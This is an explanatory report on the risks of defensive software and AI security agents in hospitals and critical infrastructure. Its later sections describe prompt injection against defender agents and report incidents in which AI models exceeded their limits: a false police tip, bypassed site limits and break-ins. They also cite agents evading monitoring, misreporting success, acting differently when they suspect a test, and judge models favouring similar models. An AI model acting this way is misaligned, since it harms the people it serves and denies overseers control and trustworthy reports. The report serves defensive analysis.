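A console can limit how many devices one administrator may erase in a given time. At Stryker, 80,000 devices were reportedly wiped in about three hours. With a limit of 50 an hour, that would have taken 1,600 hours, or about 67 days.

Another remedy is to require a second person's approval. Intune has an optional setting that holds one administrator's wipe request until another administrator approves it, so an intruder needs two accounts instead of one. This helps less if the first account can create new administrators or switch off the approval rule, so those actions need approval too. The approver also has to read each request, and someone who approves 30 a day may approve a harmful one without thinking.

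Waiting for approval can be dangerous when speed matters. If ransomware is spreading through a hospital at 3 a.m., staff may need to disconnect hundreds of computers before a second administrator wakes up. A reasonable compromise is to require approval for irreversible actions, such as wiping machines, but let staff isolate up to a fixed number of machines without it. That number should be low enough for the hospital to keep treating patients if the alarm is false.

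### Checking how the software was built

A vendor can guard against an attack like the one on Orion by building the same source code on separate systems and comparing the finished programs. If an intruder controls only one build server, the results will differ. SolarWinds adopted parallel builds after the attack. Ordinary builds often include the time or the name of a folder, so the vendor first has to remove these harmless differences, which would hide a malicious one.

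Matching builds show only that both systems used the same source code and components. If an intruder has altered the source code or a component that every build uses, all the copies will match and all will be malicious. Comparing builds doesn't catch honest mistakes either. CrowdStrike could have built its sensor on ten separate systems and got the same missing bounds check each time. Vendors of commercial security products rarely give customers the source code, so customers usually can't repeat the test and have to rely on the vendor or an outside auditor.

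### Customer control and local recovery

CrowdStrike now gives customers control over content updates, so a hospital with 5,000 computers could send new rules to 50 office machines first and leave the ward computers until the afternoon. This protects against a fault that appears only in that hospital's combination of software, which the vendor's own first ring might lack. However, the ward computers would go without the newest rules for a few hours. Also, no customer would try an update if they all waited for others to try it first.

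When a bad update or command does reach machines, the harm depends largely on whether someone has to visit each one to fix it. To avoid those visits, a sensor could return to its previous set of rules after two or three crashes in a row, without needing a network connection. Cloudflare's systems now fall back on older data in a similar way where they can.

Microsoft's Quick Machine Recovery applies this idea centrally. When a computer repeatedly fails to start, Windows enters its recovery environment, a small separate system. Microsoft can then send a repair through it to all the affected computers. In July 2024, this could have deleted CrowdStrike's faulty file without a technician having to visit each computer.

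Microsoft announced Quick Machine Recovery for Windows 11 version 24H2. It planned to turn the feature on by default for the Home edition but leave administrators to enable it on Pro and Enterprise, which run on the business computers most likely to need it. The feature needs a working network connection in the recovery environment, and Microsoft must first find the cause and prepare a repair. Quick Machine Recovery cannot restore the contents of a wiped device. It also gives one company another way to change a great many computers, so the repairs themselves need careful testing.

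### What the vendors changed, and what outsiders can check

Cloudflare has published the most detailed account. In spring 2026 it finished moving most of its internal settings to a system called Snapstone, which releases each change gradually, monitors for problems and reverses the change automatically if it finds any. Cloudflare says this covers "most cases", so some changes can still reach the whole network at once. It has also divided the system that runs customers' own programs into separate copies, and sends new versions to non-paying customers first, so they are the first to be affected by any mistakes. Wordfence, which sells firewall protection for WordPress sites, gave paying customers its protection against the July flaw the same day, while non-paying customers were due to get it 30 days later.

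Cloudflare also created backup ways into 18 important services after its access controls hindered the repair in November 2025. More than 200 employees practised using these backups on 7 April 2026.

Safety reforms can also cause outages. On 20 February 2026, a faulty change caused an outage at Cloudflare (Cloudflare, 2026). The change, part of the same safety programme, was meant to automate the removal of internet addresses that customers bring to its network, which staff had previously done by hand.

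Outsiders can confirm only part of what these companies report. A CrowdStrike customer can see the new controls and record when each file arrives. Several customers could compare those times to estimate how gradually CrowdStrike releases its rules. They cannot see which warning signs would stop a release, and CrowdStrike's root cause analysis doesn't give the size of its rings or the length of its waits. It says that two outside firms had begun reviewing the sensor's code and that a review of the whole quality process was under way, but it was published too early to include the results.

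The public learns almost immediately when a vendor's bad update causes an outage, but not when staging stops one. Months without an outage could therefore mean that staging caught several bad updates, or that there were none to catch. Vendors could settle this by publishing how many releases they halted and at which deployment ring.

### Who requires staged updates?

The most specific requirement comes from Microsoft. Version 3.0 of the terms for the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for makers of security products, requires members to release updates gradually, use deployment rings and monitor the results. Members must also test their incident-response procedures. CrowdStrike says it has met all the new standards. Microsoft's public summary gives no minimum wait or maximum size for the first ring. The terms apply to security products on Windows, so they would not cover a network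 like Cloudflare's or a wipe command sent from a console.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is legally binding but less precise, and does not prescribe rings or waiting periods. Since January 2025 it has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to test, approve and verify changes to their computer systems in a controlled way. They must also report major incidents and consider the risk of relying too heavily on one supplier. CrowdStrike's new customer controls make it easier for banks to meet the testing requirement by letting them delay the company's rules.

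DORA also lets European regulators supervise technology suppliers that they designate as critical to finance. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Microsoft but not CrowdStrike. The duty therefore falls mainly on a bank that uses Falcon, which has to secure what it needs through its contract. DORA does not cover hospitals.

Some rules instead push organizations to install updates quickly. In the last week of October 2026, CISA added the PHP2Shell flaws to its list of flaws under attack and gave US federal agencies until October 29 to install the fixes. Agencies could still test the fixes on a few servers first, but they had only days to do so.

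## What access are AI defenders being given in critical infrastructure?

As of early December 2026, most AI defenders read code and logs, or suggested fixes for people to make. A few commercial products could also disconnect a computer from the network or lock an account without human approval. The British government wants AI agents that can repair live systems in hospitals, water companies and other critical infrastructure on their own, but the agency in charge still considers making such repairs safe an unsolved problem.

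### From reading logs to changing live systems

An AI defender is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that finds weaknesses, detects attacks or acts against them. Many are agents, which plan their own steps towards a goal and use other software to carry them out.

Suppose there is a flaw in the gateway that a hospital's doctors use to connect from home. An AI defender with read-only access can examine the gateway's code, settings and logs, and report the flaw. If it may also propose fixes, it can write a new firewall rule for a technician to check and install. A hospital that trusts it further might let it install the rule itself once someone has approved it. With full autonomy, it could change the gateway without approval, and the staff would find out afterwards.

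According to the technology news site DIGIT, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar distinction in August 2026 between agents that only make suggestions or do tightly constrained, low-risk tasks and agents that can make decisions on live systems with little supervision. It told organisations to start by working out how much autonomy an agent needs.

Read access has its own risks, since logs and settings can contain passwords, like those attackers stole through Trivy. But an AI defender with read-only access can't crash the gateway by mistake.

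### Flaws in code and in government systems

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, mainly involves work on code. Anthropic gave selected organisations that make or maintain important software, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws before attackers did. The model found the 2009 flaw in ClamAV without access to any computer that ClamAV protected.

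A false alarm in this kind of work wastes a few hours of a programmer's time. A bad repair could do more harm, but it would reach customers through the vendor's usual update channel, where tests and a staged rollout might catch it.

The British government has tested AI on its own systems in two pilots, which helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and says it will extend the programme (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). That count may include weaknesses that nobody could exploit, as scanners' findings often do. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, separately told the BBC that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector (Stan, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*, 2026). Neither figure measures how many flaws the AI fixed itself.

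### Endpoint products that can act alone

Endpoint vendors already sell more autonomy than this. Microsoft Defender can investigate an alert and remove what it classifies as malicious, and customers choose whether it must wait for approval. Defender's automatic attack disruption feature combines signals from computers, email and logins. When it detects an ongoing attack with high confidence, it can immediately isolate a computer or disable a user's account. An administrator can reverse either action. The feature is older than the current wave of AI agents and does not use a language model to decide when to act, but it can already act alone in the way governments are now considering for agents.

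CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI, which uses language models, can sort alerts into real attacks and false alarms, and customers can let it close the false alarms within limits they set. CrowdStrike said in 2025 that its sorting decisions matched those of the company's own analysts more than 98% of the time. If a large hospital group had 1,000 alerts a day, a 2% error rate would mean 20 wrong decisions a day. The overall percentage doesn't show how many of those would be harmless alerts that staff checked needlessly and how many would be real attacks that nobody looked at.

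Closing an alert can amount to failing open, because an intruder whose alert has been closed can carry on. This can make it riskier than reading, even though it changes nothing on the ward computer.

### Cyber Shield's red and blue agents

Britain's Cyber Shield is a more ambitious plan. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced it in April 2026, and the NCSC published an outline on 7 July. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes pairs of AI agents working across critical infrastructure. Red agents would probe an organisation's systems for weaknesses, as an attacker would, and blue agents would defend those systems in real time. Many organisations already employ human red and blue teams to do this, but those teams test systems only occasionally, while the agents could test them continuously.

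Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists six functions that the NCSC says the Shield needs. The AI must be reliable enough, and explain itself well enough, for owners to trust it with significant changes to live systems. Agents in different organisations must be able to identify and trust each other. They must find and repair weaknesses faster than people could, and share what they learn about an attack so that others can contain it. The Shield must also scan important British internet addresses for exposed weaknesses and block threats such as known malicious domains across the country.

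ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that the planned system will start by finding weaknesses and add automatic repair later. According to The Record, national scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not.

| Programme or product | What the AI may do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Read code and suggest repairs | In use at selected organisations |
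| UK government pilots | Help to find and fix weaknesses | Piloted, with an extension announced |
| CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI | Sort alerts, and close false alarms if the customer agrees | On sale |
| Microsoft's attack disruption | Isolate computers and disable accounts alone | On sale |
| Cyber Shield's automatic repair | Change live systems alone, if their owner authorises it | Announced, with no delivery date |

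### Who would control the agents?

The NCSC calls the agents "federated", which means each organisation would keep control of its own. A water company could authorise its blue agent to install patches, while a hospital allowed its agent only to give advice. This limits how far a single bad decision could spread and leaves responsibility with people who know what the systems are for.

The published descriptions leave some doubt about how much control individual organisations would have over the agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense* describes the agents as running national operations under the control of individual organisations. Computer Weekly reports that they could run operations on behalf of the UK or under an organisation's authority, within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators. The difference would matter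 if the government ordered a domain blocked and a hospital had a good reason to refuse, such as a supplier whose website is on that domain.

National blocking is also the part of the plan most like the update channels of older defensive products. A wrongly blocked domain should be as easy to restore as the Google links that Microsoft's link checker blocked in September 2026, but until it is restored, the block could affect every organisation in the scheme.

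The government calls the Shield "sovereign" but plans to build it with leading AI companies, many of which are American. Anne Keast-Butler, director of the NCSC's parent agency, the signals intelligence service GCHQ, says a sovereign technology need not be made in the UK, as long as the country manages its suppliers and dependencies carefully. If the agents run on a foreign company's model, that company's updates become one of those dependencies.

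### A five-year aim and £60 million

In May 2026, GCHQ planned to have the national cyber shield running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. It would cover energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services. The outline published in July stated an intention to "test, iterate, scale", starting with network defenders in government and critical sectors, but gave no timetable. CPO Magazine reported that the NCSC had not answered questions about when the work would move beyond a blueprint.

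In October the Treasury gave Cyber Shield £60 million, including £25 million for British AI and security companies to compete for. It also promised to look into a regulatory sandbox for trying agentic security tools under supervision. Another £70 million will pay to set up the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Stan points out that the Treasury did not say when it would deploy any of these tools or how far they would act without human oversight.

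### What the critics say

Most public criticism of the Shield is about whether organisations could use it, and comes from people who work for security companies. Michael Adjei of Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would prevent many organisations from defending themselves at machine speed, whatever the AI could do. Adjei also doubted that public bodies could afford to run it. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked what would happen to the findings of a large-scale scanner, and whether anyone would act on them.

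Marriott's question also applies to the government's pilots. If a person needed two hours to check each of 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, the work would take 2,000 hours, more than a year for one employee. Automatic repair would avoid that delay only by skipping the human check. Galbraith (2026) makes the related point in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the success of Cyber Shield and NERV depends on execution as well as technology.

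Michael Jepson of CybaVerse objected that the organisations getting hacked today are mostly failing at the basics, with weak passwords, poor monitoring and unsafe settings. An AI agent could probably find many of those unsafe settings, so his objection works better as an argument about priorities than about what AI can do. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* replies that current problems already have solutions, and that Cyber Shield is for problems that don't yet have one. The NCSC said in July that it had not yet seen an attack on real-world systems that was autonomous from the first break-in to the last step.

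The need for speed is also disputed. The NCSC says AI has cut some of an attacker's preparation from weeks to minutes. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that attacks that run without human control are nothing new. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread by itself to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used almost two months earlier, so prompt patching would have protected most of the victims without any AI. Prompt patching doesn't help with a flaw that has no patch, or one that attackers exploit as quickly as they did the WordPress flaw of July 2026.

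### The six agencies' guidance of May 2026

Two months before the Cyber Shield outline, the NCSC and five other agencies gave much more cautious advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the NCSC and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand, covers AI agents in general. It advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to critical systems, and to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

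One of its examples is an agent that installs security patches. To do this, it has a company's permission to write almost anywhere on the company's computer disks. An insider who is not on the privileged IT staff tells the agent to install a patch everywhere and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, which destroys records that investigators might have needed.

The deletion did not require a software flaw, because the agent had more access than patching required and obeyed someone who had no right to give the order. The agencies recommend measures that would have stopped the deletion, either by limiting the agent's access or by blocking the unauthorized request: running agents where they cannot write to logs, checking the identity of whoever makes a request, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

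The agencies class this as a behaviour risk, but it overlaps with their category of privilege risks. An agent may start with too much access or gradually acquire more, and anyone who can manipulate it can then use that access. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy. The audit log shows a trusted agent taking a permitted action, so the misuse looks legitimate, much as the intruders' tokens did in the SolarWinds attack.

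Structural risks come from connecting several agents and tools. In the agencies' example, one agent plans the work, another looks up information and a third acts. A small fault makes them pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. One agent then produces false information, the others accept it, and a malicious tool inserts its own instructions. Cyber Shield's agents would exchange warnings between organisations, so they would need a way to reject false ones.

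An agent can also cause trouble while doing what someone asked. The agencies describe an agent with the goal of maximizing a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts. A hospital manager might well give an agent that goal.

The agencies want an organisation's system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They suggest widening access in stages and reducing it after failures. In separate advice that month, the NCSC said that an agent whose actions an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain is not ready for use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In August it added that organisations should not rely only on safeguards built into the model, according to the magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. An agent whose account lacks permission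 to delete logs can't delete them, even if a request persuades it to try.

### Is the advice changing?

Later statements emphasise the benefits more. On 24 July, after AI models in an OpenAI test got out of their testing environment and into another company's systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that agentic AI could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It told organisations to start with lower-risk uses and add autonomy and privileges as confidence grew. In August, NCSC New Zealand published joint guidance, *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), on using AI at every stage of defence, from governance to recovery. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a British government note accompanying an NCSC post, lists automated response among the expected uses, along with strengthening systems and investigating threats.

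The July statement is compatible with the May guidance, which also allowed autonomy to grow in stages. But neither gives a test for when an organisation has enough assurance to move to the next stage, so a vendor and a regulator could both follow the advice and still disagree about whether to let an agent patch a hospital's gateway.

The NCSC went further towards a test in September in *One does not simply defend agentically*, a post by Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture. The post starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker needs to know whether an exploit works, while a defender who knows exactly what to fix may still need a budget, a time when the system can be down, and agreement from the people who depend on it.

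Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the argument that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as its malware making contact from inside the target, while defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack also has little consequence for the attacker, whereas a defender's mistake affects the system the defender is trying to protect. A patch might take down the gateway, or a firewall rule might stop the business from working. Chismon says company boards would see little difference between such a failure and an attack, except that they can't complain to an attacker.

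The point about live systems is the stronger half of the argument, and the McAfee and CrowdStrike failures support it. The point about success signals doesn't apply to all defensive work. Someone looking for flaws in code can often prove that a flaw is real by making the program crash, which may be one reason AI has helped defenders most in finding flaws. It is much harder for an agent to confirm that it was right to isolate a nurse's computer.

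Chismon proposes judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Summarising threat reports for an analyst, a use Chismon recommends, is low-risk by all five measures. Blocking a domain nationally is easy to reverse but has enormous reach. Patching one hospital's gateway has little reach, but doctors depend on the gateway and the result may be hard to predict. The framework shows why each action is risky, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

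Chismon works for the agency that is building Cyber Shield, so these doubts carry some weight. The post says that agentic defence is not ready to rely on, and that the NCSC will publish a research agenda on how to make it safe. In the meantime, it says, organisations should keep improving their security "the traditional way". *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) advises buyers to ask a supplier what its product does on its own, what it only recommends, and how to undo a mistake.

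### Pumps, valves and power lines

Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as the pumps in a waterworks or the switches in a power grid. A mistaken shutdown usually does more harm there than in an office. An AI defender that wrongly isolates an accountant's laptop wastes an hour or two of the accountant's time, but one that wrongly isolates the computer displaying chlorine levels at a waterworks may leave the pumps adding chlorine while nobody can see the level.

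Stopping the process as well is not always safer. Cooling a furnace with molten glass inside can damage it, and a refinery can take days to restart. Operators also run control equipment for decades and often wait for planned maintenance to patch it, so an agent that installs every patch immediately could stop a working plant.

In May 2021, ransomware infected the business network of the American company Colonial Pipeline, which closed its main fuel pipeline as a precaution. The shutdown lasted about five days and left many filling stations in the south-eastern United States without fuel. People decided to close the pipeline during a real attack, but an AI defender with the same authority could do the same within seconds because of a false positive.

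The May guidance refers operators to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025. The principles hold people responsible for safety and advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They also favour sending data out of the plant for AI analysis, so that the AI system does not need permanent access to the plant. On the scale of access, the AI systems would mostly be reading and proposing.

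The May guidance also says that agents should stop and call for a human when they are unsure. In a waterworks, the pumps have to keep running when the agent stops. The company could reasonably let an agent block suspicious logins from the internet and leave all pump commands to its staff, though even blocking a login could lock out an engineer trying to repair a pump at night.

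## Do the lessons of older defensive software apply to AI defenders?

Most of the lessons apply, because an AI defender that can isolate computers or install patches can do as much damage as any older tool with the same permissions. AI also adds a new problem, because an agent can take any action its permissions allow, including one nobody programmed or requested. CrowdStrike's driver could crash a ward computer, but it could not then delete the hospital's logs, because nobody had written code for that. A hospital using an AI agent therefore needs evidence of the agent's alignment as well as its reliability. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), uses alignment to mean whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits people have set.

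### Why a defensive purpose is not enough

The argument for holding AI defenders to a high standard runs as follows:

1. Defending a live system often takes deep access to it.
2. The harm that a failure can do depends on that access, not on what the system is for.
3. A defensive purpose alone therefore does not lower the reliability or alignment that the system needs.

Stopping ransomware on a hospital ward requires permission to disconnect computers, and patching the doctors' gateway requires permission to change it. Anyone or anything with those permissions can also disconnect the wrong computers or break the gateway. McAfee's scanner and CrowdStrike's driver were both built to protect computers, but that purpose did not limit the damage when they failed. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly argues that the more access an AI agent has and the higher the stakes, the more harm it could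 do by acting wrongly or exceeding its instructions.

An AI defender's purpose does matter in other ways. A hospital can reasonably accept more risk from a defender that stops many attacks, as hospitals already do with EDR. Purpose may also affect how often the defender fails, since a model that reads logs all day has fewer chances to do harm than one told to break into a network. But a hospital has to measure how many attacks the product stops and how often it fails, because it can't infer either from the word "defender".

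### How strong are the objections?

Some of the most useful defensive work needs little access to live systems, and a model that only reads source code can't disconnect a hospital ward. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. AI can also write a mathematical proof that a program never reads outside its own memory. A small conventional program then checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. An attempt to prove this about CrowdStrike's interpreter would have exposed the missing bounds check. Such a proof would not have helped McAfee's customers, because their scanner did exactly what its rules required.

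This is a good reason to start with that kind of work, but it doesn't cover everything. AI-written patches eventually run on customers' machines, so a model that hid a weakness in a patch could do what the SolarWinds intruders did, unless a reviewer noticed. Neither bug-finding nor proofs will stop ransomware already spreading through a hospital.

A different objection is that nobody asks whether a firewall is aligned. That is because its programmers decide in advance what it can do. When a hospital lets an AI agent run commands, it has in effect approved everything those commands can do, so the agent is more like a human administrator. Hospitals vet and train their administrators, and can dismiss them. But the objection does suggest a remedy, which is to limit the agent's options in advance. If it can only choose between isolating a computer and leaving it alone, it can still choose wrongly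 but can't do anything surprising, so alignment matters less and ordinary error rates matter more.

Past failures may also seem reassuring, because most were limited and people repaired the damage. Most of CrowdStrike's customers recovered within days, and Cloudflare within hours. Serious failures of AI agents also look rare so far. When Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for unauthorised break-ins, it found four incidents, all in hacking exercises from one outside supplier.

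However, an agent's unwanted action may be harder to notice than a crash, because it can leave everything running. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. In that respect it was more like the SolarWinds attack, which went undetected for months, than the CrowdStrike outage. Luck also limited some of the damage from older software, as it did for most organisations that received SUNBURST.

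The hardest objection to answer is that attackers will use AI whether or not hospitals do. Tuncdogan argues that human experts can't substitute for the new tools, and that rapid adoption by defenders would reduce most of the short-term risk. A hospital that held out for perfectly aligned AI might lose its records to ransomware while it waited.

How much autonomy this justifies depends on the action. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is a real attack, *L* the loss that acting at once would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting without waiting for a person pays when:

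p > C / (C + L)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a prompt response to an attack would prevent a loss of $1 million. If isolating one computer by mistake costs $500, the AI defender should act when the chance of a real attack is above about 0.05%. If isolating the whole hospital by mistake costs $500,000, it should act alone only when the chance is above about 33%. A mistake that endangered patients would cost far more. The threat of faster attackers is therefore a strong argument for letting AI take small, reversible actions alone, but a much weaker one for giving it control of the whole network.

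### Old failures and their AI counterparts

| Older failure | AI counterpart | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's faulty file, 2024 | A new version of a model makes worse decisions | Nothing may crash, so the fault is harder to see |
| McAfee's false positive, 2010 | Several models misjudge the same harmless file | Using different vendors may help less |
| Flaws in antivirus engines | Hidden instructions in a file or email hijack the agent | No simple patch removes the weakness |
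| Orion's altered update, 2020 | Someone tampers with a model or with a tool it uses | Comparing two builds is less useful |
| Stryker's mass wipe, 2026 | An intruder takes over the agent's account | Very little |
| No close counterpart | The agent takes a harmful action that nobody ordered | The limits have to hold against the agent itself |

A cap on wipe commands works equally well whether an intruder is using an administrator's account or an AI agent's. Comparing builds works less well for AI because training a large model twice rarely produces identical files, so a difference between them doesn't reveal tampering.

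### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using different AI defenders in different hospitals reduces the risk of a shared failure only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

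On the smaller leaderboard, every question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. The actual pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

Choosing models from different companies reduced shared errors less than a buyer might expect. On the smaller leaderboard, after adjustment for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

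The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' preferences had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be due to error. But the maker of an unusual, harmless medical program could be shut out in the same way if every hospital's AI defender blocked it.

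The 60% figure doesn't translate directly to security. A verdict of "malicious" or "harmless" has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong will always agree. What matters is how often they are wrong about the same file. The measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), comes closer to this. In its simplest form, it is:

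κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5, halfway between independence and perfect agreement. The full version also accounts for which wrong answer each model gave and how confident it was.

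Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar errors. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

This also affects plans to have one AI check another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers and found that all nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

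Neither study included a security task, and both used models from early 2025 or earlier. A second model may still be useful. When Ron and colleagues had three AI-written programs vote, the group failed much less often than a single program. But a hospital should not assume that two AI defenders will fail independently just because they have different brand names.

### Prompt injection

AI defenders have to read hostile text, much as antivirus engines have to open hostile files. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is examining as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that material. For example, an email to a nurse might contain a line telling the hospital's AI defender to trust the sender and turn off alerts for the nurse's computer. In May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate gives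 the example of a phishing email that causes an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware.

This makes the AI defender a confused deputy, because the sender uses the defender's permission to turn off alerts. Attackers can also reach an agent through its tools. In another of the Directorate's examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a company's purchasing agent. The agent has broad access to the company's finances, so the attacker can use it to change contracts and approve payments.

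Programmers can fix an overflow in an antivirus engine by adding a bounds check. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, because a harmful instruction may be worded just like a legitimate one. Training can make a model more resistant, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings, and one that succeeds may work against every organization using the same model.

A hospital can still limit what a successful injection achieves by separating reading from acting, much as Microsoft's sandbox does in Defender. One model reads the email and fills in a short form with the computer at risk, the type of threat, and the model's certainty. A conventional program then uses the form to decide whether to isolate the computer. An attacker who hijacks the model could make it report that a malicious email is harmless or get a computer isolated for no reason, but could not get a disk wiped, because the form has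 no field for that.

### Actions nobody asked for

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One of those pages had a police form, and the model used it to claim that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

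Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive. The company explained that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The police system flagged the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it, but the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

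Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases where Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a fee or access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the real-world effects minimal and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A hospital that gave its AI defender a list of forbidden actions could have the same trouble Anthropic had with the police form. A short list of permitted actions, enforced by separate software, would be safer.

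Anthropic considers the four break-ins it found in its search much more serious. In each, a Claude model was trying to retrieve a secret from a fictional target as part of an exercise. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that everything was a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

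Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When re-runs included clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. That is encouraging for hospitals, which can tell an agent exactly which systems it may touch, although they shouldn't rely on the agent to obey.

The British government had a similar incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during one of AISI's tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often attacked even when it would say, if asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. It found similar results in models from other companies. Models also broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during the OpenAI test that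 prompted the Australian Signals Directorate's July statement.

All these models had orders to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found other problems in 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents helped to write software. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Some agents added code to the main version of a program without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. If an AI defender did 100 repair jobs a day and misreported its success in 2% of them, the hospital would get two unreliable reports a day, with no obvious way to tell which ones.

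Accounts differ on the part an AI agent played in an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system in December 2025, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate it. The outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the outage affected only one service in one region and was caused by human error. It said that an engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool.

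Both accounts could be true, because Amazon's explains why the deletion was possible and the newspaper's explains why it happened. If Amazon is right that the permissions were the real problem, the incident supports the argument from access, since correcting them would have prevented the outage whatever the agent chose to do.

### Testing a model that suspects a test

A staged rollout works because the first computers to receive an update behave like the rest. The intruders behind SUNBURST deliberately undermined this safeguard by making the malware wait two weeks before acting. An AI model may also undermine it, without anyone planning this, if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

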